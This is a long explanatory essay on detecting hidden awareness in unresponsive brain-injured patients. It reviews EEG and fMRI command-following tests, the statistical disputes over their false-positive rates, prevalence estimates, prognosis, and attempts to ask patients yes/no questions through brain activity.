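Suppose a patient's jaw is tense in some blocks and slack in others, for reasons unrelated to the task, so that every trial in a tense block contains the same muscle noise. If the classifier relies on that noise, it will give all 15 trials in a block the same label, "hand" or "toes", and get them all right or all wrong. In this extreme case, the 180 trials in six hand blocks and six toe blocks amount to only about 12 independent guesses, and a score of 60 per cent or more could easily occur by chance.

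If trials are independent and nobody is doing the task, scores far above or far below chance should both be rare, but if trials come in clumps, both should be common. Goldfine and his colleagues checked this by applying the classifier to many different moments in the patients' recordings, and found too many scores at both extremes. Clumped trials can explain why a classifier would do much worse than guessing, but imagined movement cannot.

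A second problem was the use of neighbouring blocks for testing. A patient's state drifts over an hour, and two blocks recorded close together may differ in ways unrelated to hands and toes. When the reanalysts tested the classifier on hand and toe blocks from different parts of the session, its accuracy fell to chance in one of the three "positive" patients and below chance in another. It also fell to chance in one of the healthy volunteers, so such a drop does not prove that a person was not trying.

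They then recalculated the odds without assuming that trials were independent. They shuffled the labels "hand" and "toes" among whole blocks, ran the classifier again, and repeated this for many arrangements. If a patient had followed the instructions, the true labels should give better accuracy than nearly all the shuffled ones. On this test, only the thirteenth patient's result was still significant.

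The reanalysts dismissed that result too, because the study had tested 16 people. Even if none of the 16 could do the task, a 5 per cent threshold would give a 56 per cent chance of at least one false positive. After they corrected for this, no patient's result was significant.

Cruse's team replied that the reanalysis had only moved the p-values for two of their three patients just past the usual threshold of 0.05, to 0.06 and 0.09. They added that the third patient's result remained significant unless corrected for the number of patients, and that they knew of no group in the field that routinely made this correction, "including the critics themselves" (quoted in Neuroskeptic, 2013, *Another Scuffle In The Coma Ward*, a blog post for *Discover* magazine).

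The thirteenth patient completed only four pairs of blocks, which allow 35 distinct arrangements of the labels. The lowest possible p-value was therefore 1 in 35, or about 0.029, which is the value this patient obtained. The strictest common correction for testing 16 patients would require about 0.003, so with this little data even a perfect performance would have failed it. However, the classifier also distinguished the patient's hand trials from toe trials in the half-second before the tone, when the patient did not yet have a movement to imagine. The original paper had reported no such effect, which Cruse later attributed to a typographical error. The same effect appeared in one healthy volunteer, possibly because the volunteer was still responding to the previous tone.

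For the other patients, the critics have the stronger case. Among 16 people who cannot do the task, one or two will score 0.09 or lower by luck, so three such scores are not very surprising. As a group, the 16 patients' results looked no different from chance. The reanalysts also searched directly for the weakening of rhythms that accompanies imagined movement, and found it in the healthy volunteers but in none of the patients. So even if the classifier had detected something real, it was probably not the normal sign of imagining a movement. Neuroskeptic also thought the patients' recordings contained too many muscle spikes to be reliable.

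None of this shows that the three patients were unaware. The reanalysts wrote that the results failed to reach significance and avoided calling them negative. But the 2011 study does not give good grounds for thinking that those patients followed a command, and a family told otherwise would have had reason to be upset.

### Better evidence from simpler commands

Cruse's group had already simplified the task by the time the dispute reached print. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) asked a man who had been vegetative for 12 years to try to move his left or right hand, with rests in between. Trying to move is easier to understand than imagining a movement, and the two hands should produce responses on opposite sides of the brain. The researchers used four scalp locations instead of 25 and report that the man's brain activity showed attempts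 to move on command.

Researchers can also test the same patient with both EEG and a brain scanner. A muscle twitch can contaminate an EEG but does not produce activity in the parahippocampal gyrus on a scan, so agreement between the two methods is harder to dismiss as an artifact. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* describes a patient who was judged vegetative in all 21 bedside examinations over two years. In the scanner, this patient produced the expected activity for both imagined movement and imagined navigation. In the EEG test, the rhythm weakened on the side of the brain opposite the hand the patient was imagining. A second patient with a vegetative diagnosis showed no response on either test.

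A third patient in the study, who was in the minimally conscious state "plus", showed no significant activity in the scanner but a clear response on EEG. This is the less worrying of the two kinds of mismatch, because the scanner may have missed a weak response or the patient may have been drowsy that day.

Lab Manager's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* describes a 2019 study in which Jan Claassen, a neurologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used the EEG method in intensive care. The 104 patients had recent brain injuries. None was paralysed, but none could talk or follow a command to move. Alongside the standard daily examination, staff repeatedly asked them to open and close a hand and then to stop. A machine-learning program compared the EEG after the two commands. If the difference was consistent, the researchers counted the patient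 as having understood the command without being able to carry it out. About one in seven patients showed a consistent difference within days of the injury.

This pair of commands partly answers Nachev and Husain's 2007 criticism. They wanted two instructions about the same activity, one to do it and one not to, and here both commands mention opening and closing a hand. A reaction to the word "hand" should therefore appear after both and cancel out when the two are compared. The commands still sound different, and a program could in principle learn to tell the sound of "stop" from that of its opposite, so the evidence is stronger if the difference in brain activity persists well after the voice has finished.

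Claassen tested patients day after day because their awareness fluctuates. He also warned that a poorly designed test or a badly applied analysis can make an artefact look like brain activation, which by then was no longer only a theoretical concern. The commands must be precisely synchronised with the recording, and the analysis needs extra computers that most intensive care units do not have readily available.

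### Tests that ask the patient to do nothing

The tests described so far, which researchers call active, require the patient to do something on request. A passive test measures how the brain responds to a stimulus, or how it behaves at rest, without requiring the patient to do anything. Owen's team gave the woman a passive test in 2006 when they played her sentences, and an active one when they told her to imagine playing tennis.

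Passive tests can detect awareness in patients whom active tests miss. The brain of an aware patient who no longer understands speech may still respond to a stimulus in a way that indicates consciousness, but it is difficult to know which responses do.

One test uses a magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head to make a small patch of cortex fire, and an EEG to record how the activity spreads. In dreamless sleep and under most anaesthetics, the response stays near the coil or spreads as a simple wave. In someone who is awake or dreaming, it travels to distant regions and keeps changing as it goes. Researchers measure the complexity of the response by compressing the recording, since a repetitive pattern shrinks much more than a complex one. Silvia Casarotto, Marcello Massimini and colleagues (2016) chose their cut-off by testing people who could report, at the time or on waking, whether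 they had been conscious, and then applied it to patients who could not.

This way of setting the cut-off is sensible because it relies on people's own reports. But it again applies a rule drawn from people who can report to people who cannot, many of whom have large holes in their cortex that might change the response for reasons unrelated to consciousness. A high score from a vegetative patient is a good reason to suspect awareness, but it does not show that she understands her name or knows where she is.

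The newest passive tests combine several measurements. In January 2026, Healthcare in Europe's *Tool opens new way to detect awareness in unresponsive patients* reported on a system by Dragana Manasova, Jacobo Sitt and colleagues at the Paris Brain Institute and elsewhere. They recruited nearly 400 patients in France, Germany and Italy and combined six techniques: EEG at rest, EEG while the patient heard sounds, three kinds of MRI (showing the brain's anatomy, activity and nerve connections), and a scan of the brain's energy use. Machine-learning software turned the results into a probability, and its predictions improved with more techniques.

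Techniques that measure brain activity, such as EEG and scans of energy use, were the most useful for judging a patient's present state, while those that show physical damage were better at predicting recovery. Sometimes one technique indicated more consciousness than another, especially in patients who later improved. Manasova and Sitt's team suspect that these patients had "islands of consciousness" that the bedside examination missed. That is plausible, but a patient who later improved was not necessarily aware when tested. Software trained on bedside diagnoses can also reproduce their errors.

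Only one of the two kinds of test offers a possible way to learn a patient's wishes. A patient who imagines tennis when asked has shown that she can receive a message and send one back, so it may be possible to ask her questions. A patient with a complex response to a magnetic pulse may be just as aware and have wishes just as strong, but she cannot express them through this test.

### Which findings deserve the name

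In *Covert consciousness*, Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues (2025) propose using that term for three findings in behaviourally unresponsive patients: a complex response to an electrical or magnetic pulse, a highly differentiated EEG response, and deliberate changes in brain activity on command. Researchers have treated each of these, with varying confidence, as evidence of consciousness. Aubinet and colleagues would use the term when speaking to clinicians, families and the public, with qualifiers suited to the context.

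The rival names are more cautious about what a test reveals, or more specific. "Covert brain complexity" describes what is measured without implying that the patient is experiencing anything. "Cognitive motor dissociation" excludes patients with only passive results. "Cortically mediated state" comes from the French neurologist Lionel Naccache, who argued in 2018 that the behaviours used to diagnose the minimally conscious state prove that the cortex is at work but not that the patient is conscious. If he is right, there is even more reason to doubt that an EEG response without any behaviour proves consciousness.

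Laureys and colleagues preferred "unresponsive" to "unaware" because it kept an inference out of the name. By the same reasoning, "covert consciousness" is a step backwards. Aubinet and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that the current mix of terms leaves families and even clinicians unsure whether they are talking about the same thing. A single plain phrase is easier to explain than "covert brain complexity".

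The qualifiers help only if people use them. If a doctor tells a son that his father has covert consciousness, the son will probably assume that his father can hear and understand him. That is true if the father's brain activity showed him following a command, but nobody knows whether it is true when the evidence is only his brain's response to a magnetic pulse.

### Why the intention does not reach the muscles

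Naccache raised a more basic difficulty in the same issue of *Science* as the 2006 case. According to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, he asked why the woman did not move if she was conscious, since her motor pathways seemed undamaged. He also warned against generalising from her to other vegetative patients, most of whom have far more extensive brain damage.

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the pons explains the paralysis. Many patients with cognitive motor dissociation have no such break in the pathway to the muscles. In the intensive care study, none of the patients was paralysed, yet some responded to the command on EEG without moving their hands.

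One explanation is a break further upstream, between the thalamus and the primary motor cortex. The thalamus is a relay station deep in the brain, and the primary motor cortex is the strip that sends the final command to the muscles. Davinia Fernández-Espejo, Stéphanie Rossit and Adrian Owen tested this idea in *A Thalamocortical Mechanism for the Absence of Overt Motor Behavior in Covertly Aware Patients* (2015). They scanned 15 healthy volunteers as they moved or imagined moving, and modelled how the regions influenced each other. The thalamus drove the motor cortex when the volunteers moved but not when they imagined moving. A person with a damaged link between the two might therefore be able to imagine a movement but not make it.

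The team then traced the nerve fibres in two patients. One met all the criteria for the vegetative state but had repeatedly followed commands in the scanner. The other had a similar injury but could follow commands by moving. The fibres between the thalamus and motor cortex were damaged in the first patient but not in the second. This matches the prediction from the volunteers, but the comparison involves only two patients, and two badly injured brains will differ in many places.

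In a later and much larger study from Claassen's group, *Injury patterns associated with cognitive motor dissociation* (2023), Eva Franzova and colleagues examined the MRI scans of 107 unresponsive patients in intensive care, 21 of whom had followed a command on EEG. None of the 21 had damage to the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, which helps to keep a person awake, but some of the other patients did. Several of the 21 had damage to the globus pallidus and putamen, deep structures that work with the thalamus and the front of the brain to start and regulate movement. Others had damage across both sides of the cortex instead. So injuries in different places may disrupt some step between understanding a command and moving, while leaving a person awake and able to understand.

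A patient could also have a working pathway for movement but too little drive to use it, like the woman who "woke up" on an antidepressant. In others, the signal may reach the muscles but produce a movement too slight for anyone at the bedside to notice, as the camera study in Stony Brook suggests.

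## How many patients follow commands covertly, and what a test result means

Four years after the tennis experiment, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, gave two imagery tasks to 54 patients in scanners in Cambridge and Liège. Five of them (9 per cent) changed their brain activity on request. When the researchers re-examined those five at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and no visible voluntary movement in the other two. So only about 4 per cent of the patients had awareness that the bedside examination could not detect. Later studies report higher figures, and often don't separate patients who responded only in the scanner from all those who responded there.

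### The six-centre count

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* is the usual source for "one in four". Researchers at six centres pooled results they had collected between 2006 and 2023. They excluded 125 of the 478 patients in their database, most because they had no score on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised or no brain test, and 16 because their recordings could not be interpreted. The remaining 353 adults came from intensive care units, hospital wards, rehabilitation facilities, nursing homes and the community. Half had a traumatic injury, and the median time since injury for all 353 was about eight months.

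Every patient had at least one bedside score within a week of the brain test, from an examiner who did not know the brain results. Some centres asked patients to imagine playing tennis, and others asked them to open and close a hand or to imagine doing so. A patient counted as positive if either fMRI or EEG showed a response.

Of the 241 patients who followed no command and said nothing intelligible at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) tested positive. Of the other 112, who had followed commands, spoken or otherwise shown that they were beyond that stage, only 43 (38 per cent) tested positive. McDonough reports that the study's first author, Yelena Bodien, was most surprised that 69 plainly conscious people had failed the test.

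The counts in the paper allow a closer look at who passed. Some of these groups are small.

| Patients | Positive, among those who followed no command at the bedside | Positive, among those who followed commands or spoke |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both fMRI and EEG | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
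| Traumatic injury | 39 of 108 (36%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cardiac arrest or lack of oxygen | 4 of 45 (9%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Stroke or bleeding | 9 of 48 (19%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Other causes | 8 of 40 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Within 28 days of injury | 12 of 72 (17%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Later than 28 days | 48 of 169 (28%) | 33 of 94 (35%) |

The results for visibly responsive patients, in the right-hand column, help us interpret those for unresponsive patients in the left. After a cardiac arrest, the test missed 11 of the 12 responsive patients, so the 9 per cent positive rate among unresponsive patients is only weak evidence that few of them can follow a command. After a stroke or a bleed, about half of the responsive patients tested positive, so the low rate among unresponsive patients is stronger evidence, though 17 patients is a small sample.

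The share of patients who pass also depends a good deal on whether they have one test or two, partly because a second test gives them another chance. If 18 per cent of patients pass the fMRI test and 13 per cent pass the EEG test, and the results are unrelated, about 29 per cent should pass at least one. The actual figure was 46 per cent, so the patients who had both tests probably differed from the others in some way, perhaps in which centre they attended.

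### One in five, for patients thought unconscious

Of the 60 patients who tested positive, 32 were in the minimally conscious state "minus", so the bedside examination had already shown that they were aware. The other 28 were among the study's 140 patients in a coma or a vegetative state. The test was therefore positive in 20 per cent of the patients whom doctors believed to be unconscious, and in 32 per cent of the "minus" patients.

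Writers often miss this distinction. Hawkins, for example, gives "up to 1 in 4" as the figure for patients with a vegetative diagnosis, but the correct figure is one in five. The difference is not large, but a family asking whether a vegetative relative might be aware needs the figure based on the 28 patients, not the 60.

Even the 20 per cent probably includes some people who would have shown signs of awareness if they had been examined more than once. The study required only one bedside score, and the repeated examinations in Liège showed that a single session often misses such signs. Monti's team also found signs that earlier examinations had missed in three of their five patients. Bedside examinations and brain tests are both imperfect, so a positive scan after a single bedside session may partly reflect signs that the session missed.

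### Why the centres got such different answers

The share of patients who tested positive ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another. Some researchers enrolled intensive care patients consecutively, while others recruited people with old injuries whose caregivers had put them forward. Everyone in the second group had survived, often for years, and had access to a research hospital with a scanner. Some families may have sought a test because they had noticed possible signs of awareness.

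This could be why people tested later were more often positive. Nicholas Schiff, the study's senior author, gave MDedge a different reason: people with severe brain injuries go on improving, so more of them have recovered the ability by the time of a later test. Both could be true. The positive patients were also younger, with a median age of about 30 compared with 45, and more often had a traumatic injury. Because the study looked at each factor separately, it can't show how much of the difference comes from time, age or the cause of the injury.

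The centres also analysed their data differently, and some tested patients more than once. For each method, the researchers used a patient's best result, and they could not determine how many worse results they had left out. Using the best result is sensible when patients' alertness comes and goes, but it also makes a positive result by chance more likely.

The 25 per cent is therefore an average over a particular mixture of patients, tests and hospitals, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not a prevalence. The study is also less independent of earlier work than its size suggests, because two-thirds of the 353 patients had taken part in previous studies.

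### Other estimates

A 2015 meta-analysis of 37 studies, summarised by Massachusetts General Hospital, found responses to commands in 14 per cent of vegetative and 32 per cent of minimally conscious patients. These rates are fairly close to the six-centre figures, though the vegetative rate is somewhat lower. Scientific American's *Some People Who Appear to Be in a Coma* gives a range of 15 to 20 per cent for patients who seem to be in a coma or otherwise unresponsive. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* reports that 7 of 50 patients tested positive in the largest command study using near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen.

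The highest recent estimate comes from *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a meta-analysis by Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Academy of Neurology. It covers 94 studies and 2,652 patients, and puts the overall rate at 33 per cent. The rate was 31.5 per cent for tests that ask the patient to do something. Rates were higher with EEG (36 per cent) than with fMRI (22 per cent), and lower in acute settings (23 per cent) than in chronic ones.

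Studies with stricter rules for calling a result positive found fewer positives, and studies with more EEG sessions per patient found more. One possible explanation is that strict rules miss real responses and extra sessions catch patients when they are able to respond. Another is that many positives are false, since loose rules and extra sessions also produce more false positives. Pooling the 94 studies cannot show which explanation is right.

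*Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (Du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 to 16,000 vegetative patients in the United Kingdom, and up to three times as many minimally conscious patients. If the 20 per cent applied to the vegetative patients, between 800 and 3,200 of them would respond to a command in a brain test. It may well not apply, given where it comes from, and the number of vegetative patients is even more uncertain.

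### From positive tests to people who can follow commands

The share of patients who test positive can differ from the share who can follow commands, because the tests miss some patients who have the ability and wrongly identify some who don't. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the ability who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

Positives come from both groups, so:

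positive rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity))

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (positive rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the test's sensitivity is 38 per cent, the share of visibly responsive patients who passed, and its specificity is assumed to be 95 per cent, then the 25 per cent positive rate implies that about 61 per cent of patients [(0.25 − 0.05) / (0.38 − 0.05)] could follow commands. In a group of 1,000, that is 606 patients, of whom the test would detect 230. It would also wrongly flag 20 of the 394 who could not follow commands. Of the 250 positive results, 92 per cent would be correct. Of the 750 patients who tested negative, 376, or about half, could follow commands.

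The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Share who can follow commands | Share of positives that are right | Share of negatives who can follow commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 100% | 54% |
| 95% | 61% | 92% | 50% |
| 90% | 54% | 81% | 44% |
| 80% | 28% | 42% | 23% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the test's specificity were 80 per cent, more than half of the positives would be wrong. At 75 per cent, the test would flag a quarter of a group in which nobody could follow commands, so the study could have produced its headline result without any covertly responsive patients. Changing the sensitivity also matters, but less. With a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, about 31 per cent of all patients would be able to follow commands, but only 12 per cent of those who tested negative would.

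These figures show how much the conclusion can change with the same data, and none should be quoted as an estimate. They also concern the ability to follow commands, not awareness in general, so an aware patient who no longer understands speech is counted as lacking that ability.

### How often the tests miss people

The 38 per cent figure is the best available guide to sensitivity, but a weak one. Some of the 112 patients may have qualified by speaking rather than by following a command. All of them could also show what they understood, and covertly aware patients may perform differently. A patient with a severely damaged motor pathway but an otherwise healthy cortex might do better on an imagery task than someone who can squeeze a hand twice before drifting off. But many unresponsive patients are more badly injured overall and might do worse.

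The tests are harder than a bedside command. Squeezing a hand takes a second, whereas an imagery task takes minutes of sustained attention and some memory for the instructions. Even healthy people sometimes fail. In the six centres' validation groups, which had 5 to 16 volunteers each, between 70 and 100 per cent showed a response. Harvard Gazette's *Finding signs of life when it matters most* describes an intensive care study by Brian Edlow, a neurologist in Boston, in which about a quarter of the healthy controls had no detectable response when they imagined squeezing a hand.

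Sensitivity also varies in the table of results above, ranging from 8 per cent after cardiac arrest to 58 per cent in patients who had both fMRI and EEG.

### How often the tests see commands that nobody followed

Specificity is harder to measure because it requires a group of patients who definitely cannot follow commands, and nobody knows how to identify them. Researchers in the six-centre study argued that false positives should be rare because a patient has to produce the right pattern for minutes, and because they used automated analyses with statistical corrections to exclude chance results.

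In the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) tested ten published analyses on ordinary EEG recordings from patients who had been given no study commands. They assigned each recording an imaginary schedule of commands and ran the analyses as if the commands had been real, so any positive result had to be false. They began with 974 patients, fixed their rules, and then repeated the test on 730 new patients.

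Seven of the ten analyses called between 0 and 6.9 per cent of the first group positive. The analysis from Claassen's 2019 intensive care study gave the 6.9 per cent, and then 3.4 per cent in the new patients. The other three did much worse:

- A 2011 test by Goldfine, Schiff and others, which compares the strength of brain rhythms, called 23 per cent positive.
- The rule that du Bois and colleagues used to select patients for training on a brain-computer interface called 22 per cent positive.
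- A 2018 rule for a test based on vibrations on the skin called 14 per cent positive. The rule is met by three correct guesses out of ten, when each has a one in eight chance of being right by luck, so a rate of about 12 per cent is what one would expect.

The rates were similar in the new patients, 544 people who were comatose a day after a cardiac arrest. The same three rules classified between 12 and 27 per cent of them as positive.

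Goldfine's group criticised Damian Cruse's 2011 study for treating tones in the same block as independent, but their own test from the same year has a related fault because it treats several measurements from one command as separate pieces of evidence. When Gorenshtein and colleagues counted each command as one piece of evidence, the false-positive rate in new patients fell from 23 per cent to under 1 per cent. The corrected test still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting, so this problem seems fixable.

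Repeating a test raises the chance of a false positive unless the threshold allows for the repeats. For each of 639 patients, the researchers took seven separate runs of the test from a single long recording. The 2018 rule gave a false positive in 14 per cent of patients when only one run counted, and in 63 per cent when any of the seven could count. Doctors have good reason to test several times, because a patient's condition fluctuates, so the need to repeat tests conflicts with the need to avoid false positives.

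I would not read these as the false-positive rates of the original studies, and neither do Gorenshtein and colleagues. They rebuilt most of the analyses from published descriptions. Their first version of the du Bois rule classified 26.5 per cent of recordings as positive, and a second version, written from the same paper, classified 96 per cent as positive. The recordings were also silent, and a patient who hears a command but doesn't follow it may still react to the sound, which could raise the false-positive rate.

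The six-centre results limit how high the false-positive rate can be. As long as patients who can follow commands are at least as likely to test positive as those who cannot, the false-positive rate cannot be higher than the overall positive rate. Among unresponsive patients who had only an EEG, 13 per cent tested positive, so the EEG tests at those centres cannot have had a false-positive rate of 23 per cent, allowing for some chance variation in the sample. At the centre where only 2 per cent tested positive, false positives must have been rare. These results support the upper rows of the table for patients who had one test, but they are weaker evidence for patients who had both, because those patients had two chances of a false positive.

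### When two tests disagree

In the six-centre study, however, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Agreement is measured with kappa, which is 0 when two tests agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For fMRI and EEG, kappa was between 0.02 and 0.04, so knowing that a patient had passed one test was almost no help in predicting whether she would pass the other.

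If both tests detect the same ability, their results should agree to some extent, even if each misses many patients. Suppose each test had a 25 per cent positive rate and made its errors independently of the other. With the 95 per cent specificity from the illustration, kappa would be about 0.14. With 80 per cent specificity, it would be about 0.03, which is what the researchers found. With no false positives, a kappa of 0.03 would mean that roughly nine in ten patients could follow commands and each test caught about a quarter of them, which is hard to believe of people with injuries this severe.

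This is a rough argument, because the errors are probably not independent. Metal implants and head movement spoil a scan, muscle noise spoils an EEG, and a patient may be awake for one and asleep for the other. The researchers suggest that awareness fluctuated or that the two methods measure somewhat different things. Still, many false positives would also produce low agreement, and nobody has ruled them out as part of the explanation.

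A newer study from Claassen's group at Columbia found much better agreement between two EEG tests. Arab48's *بدون جراحة* (2026) reports that 13 of 41 unresponsive intensive care patients could control a tone with their brain activity, including all eight who had passed a separate test for cognitive motor dissociation. Those counts give a kappa of about 0.69. Both tests use EEG and are built around hand movements, so they share some sources of noise, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than a matching brain scan would be. But the agreement would be hard to explain if positives on the separate test were mostly luck.

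### One patient's result

The same test result can mean different things for different patients, depending on how likely they were to be able to follow commands before the test. For example, two hypothetical patients test positive on a test with 38 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. One is a young man with a head injury, from a group in which 60 per cent can follow commands, so the chance that he can is about 92 per cent. The other is an older woman after a long cardiac arrest, from a group in which 10 per cent can, so the chance that she can is about 46 per cent.

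A second positive result from a different method would raise her chance to about 87 per cent, if the errors of the two tests are unrelated. Repeating the same test on the same equipment would raise it less, because whatever caused a false positive the first time may do so again.

Negative results are much less informative. The young man's chance of being able to follow commands would fall only from 60 per cent to about 50 after one negative test, and to about 40 after two. If he is deaf or can no longer understand speech, he will fail every test for that reason, and further negatives will add nothing. David Fischer, a neurologist in Philadelphia, told McDonough that when families ask whether a patient knows they are there, he says he doesn't know, because current tests can detect some consciousness but cannot completely rule it out.

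A doctor could explain a positive result better to a family if the laboratory reported how often its exact procedure gives positives in recordings without commands, and how often it detects people known to be responding. Gorenshtein and colleagues recommend reporting both rates, along with the number of attempts permitted.

### Recovery after a positive test

In the first days after an injury, a positive result is a good sign for recovery. According to Lab Manager, half of the patients with a positive EEG in Claassen's 2019 study went on to follow spoken commands before they left hospital, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

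McDonough gives a wider gap for the longer term. Fewer than half of positive patients (41 per cent) reached functional independence within a year, against 10 per cent of the rest. Independence here means being able to do things like eat, dress and go to the toilet. McDonough credits a 2019 Columbia study, but the figures may come from a 2022 paper by Egbebike and others on how quickly such patients regain function.

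The tone study shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Four of the 13 patients who controlled the tone regained consciousness before discharge, compared with one of the 28 who did not. With only five recoveries, a different outcome for one or two patients would change the comparison considerably. In the near-infrared study, the seven positive patients were also more likely to have a favourable outcome. Across eight studies, Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young found that positive patients gained more on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised than negative ones. The average difference was large, at 1.4 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from 0.4 to 2.4.

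McDonough calls the evidence mixed and reports that some researchers found no link between covert command following and recovery, though she does not name the studies. The encouraging results come mostly from acute care, where many patients are still improving anyway. A person who can imagine playing tennis five years after an injury may have been able to do so for most of that time without regaining any movement, so there is less reason to expect that the scan marks the start of a recovery.

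It is also unclear how much the test adds to what doctors already know. Patients who tested positive in the six-centre study were younger and more often had traumatic injuries, and such patients tend to do better whatever their scan results. These differences could explain some of the gap between 41 and 10 per cent. Withdrawing life support after a negative test can also widen the gap, because patients who die can no longer recover.

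An early negative result is a poor reason to give up hope. Of every 100 patients like those in the 2019 study, about 15 would test positive on EEG, and seven or eight of them would follow commands by discharge. About 22 of the 85 who tested negative would also do so. Roughly three-quarters of the patients who recovered that ability in hospital would therefore have tested negative.

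## Asking questions through brain activity

A patient who can imagine either of two scenes on request can use one to mean "yes" and the other to mean "no". Martin Monti, Audrey Vanhaudenhuyse and their colleagues tried this with one of the five people who had followed commands in their scanners. He is Patient 23 in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*. About a quarter of tested patients who follow no command at the bedside follow one in a brain test, but very few have gone on to answer a question.

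### Patient 23

Patient 23 was 22 years old. A road accident had damaged his brain five years earlier, and doctors diagnosed a permanent vegetative state 17 months after the crash. Specialists confirmed the diagnosis about two years later, after a month of assessment.

The session began with two localizer scans, which record the activity that each kind of imagery produces in the patient's brain. He imagined playing tennis in the first and walking through familiar streets or his home in the second, with the usual rests in between. His supplementary motor area became active when he imagined tennis, and his parahippocampal gyrus when he imagined walking.

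The researchers then asked him a question, such as "Is your father's name Alexander?", and told him to imagine tennis for yes and the walk for no. During the scan, he heard only "answer" at the start of each imagery period and "relax" at the start of each rest. Daniel Greenberg had objected in 2007 that the last word of an instruction might set off brain activity without the patient's involvement. Here the cue was the same for both answers, so its sound could not have produced tennis activity after one question and walking activity after another.

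To read the answer, the team calculated how closely the activity in the two regions matched each localizer scan. To use invented numbers, imagining tennis might raise activity by 10 units in the motor region and 1 in the place region, while imagining the walk raises it by 2 and 8. A question scan with increases of 7 and 2 is much closer to tennis, so the answer is yes. The method needs no fixed threshold and can still work when the signal is weaker than in the localizer scans, which is useful with a patient who may be getting tired.

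The team chose questions about the patient's life that they could not answer themselves, and compared his answers with the facts only after they had read the scans. With 16 healthy volunteers, the method gave the right answer to all 48 questions. Patient 23's brain activity clearly matched one of the two patterns on five of his six questions, and all five answers were correct. On the sixth, the last of the session, the two regions showed almost no activity.

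### Luck, and a silence

Someone who guesses has a one in two chance of getting each question right, so the chance of five correct guesses in a row is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32 (about 3 per cent). Five wrong answers would have suggested that the patient had swapped the two scenes. If the researchers would have counted that as communication too, the chance of being misled by luck doubles to 1 in 16.

In another way, 1 in 32 understates the evidence. It is only the probability of getting five right answers by chance, assuming that each scan showed an answer. A patient who was not doing the task would be unlikely to produce activity in the right region at the right times in five scans in a row.

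The five answers are much weaker evidence of how reliable a sixth would be. A patient who answered correctly only 55 per cent of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out any accuracy below 86 per cent by the same standard would take 20 correct answers in a row.

*Cogito ergo sum by MRI* (2010), an editorial published with the study in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, repeated Nachev and Husain's warning that brain activity is not sufficient evidence of the behaviour that usually accompanies it. That warning had some force against the 2006 tennis scan, but it has less against the evidence from Patient 23, whose brain activity carried true information about his family, including his father's name. Neither the cue nor the people reading the scans could have supplied that information, and a reflex is unlikely to have produced it.

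Nobody knows why the sixth scan was blank. He may have fallen asleep, missed the question or forgotten which scene meant yes. He may have been worn out, since the question came last. He may not have known the answer, or he may have known it and preferred not to say. His awareness may simply have faded for a few minutes, as it does in many patients with his kind of injury. (Bedside examinations after the scan found slight and inconsistent signs of awareness, although doctors still could not communicate with him there.)

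A blank scan looks the same whether the patient was asleep, didn't know the answer or didn't want to give it, so it cannot count as a "no". The difference would matter a great deal if the question were about the patient's treatment. Researchers could ask patients to imagine a third scene to mean "I don't know" or "I don't want to answer". This would distinguish a refusal from sleep, but it would also give a badly injured person one more rule to remember.

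### Listening for a word

The tennis code is arbitrary, and the patient has to remember that tennis means yes while producing imagery for minutes at a time. Lorina Naci and Adrian Owen tested a simpler method in *Making every word count for nonresponsive patients* (2013). The patient heard the word "yes" or "no" repeated among spoken numbers and concentrated on the word that was his answer. Paying attention to a sound strengthens the brain's response to it, so a scanner can show which word he was listening for.

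Naci and Owen tested three patients, and all three could follow a command by directing their attention. Two also answered questions correctly. One of the two had been diagnosed as vegetative and, according to Western University's *researchers unresponsive patient communicates after 12 years of silence* (2013), had been unresponsive for 12 years when he answered questions such as "Are you in a hospital?" Goldfine, who had led the critical reanalysis of the 2011 EEG study, wrote in *Sometimes Coma Is Not a Coma* (2014) that such protocols may let clinicians find out whether some unresponsive patients can hear, understand and respond to questions.

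*Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI* explains that researchers validated the imagery method with autobiographical questions because relatives could confirm the answers. It adds that the method immediately raises the question of what to ask. Relatives already know the patient's name, but they want to know the things that only he can tell them.

In November 2012, the BBC reported that Owen's team had put such a question to Scott Routley, asking him in the scanner whether he was in pain. His brain activity indicated that he was not. Routley, a Canadian who was very probably the same man, had been thought vegetative since a car accident 12 years earlier.

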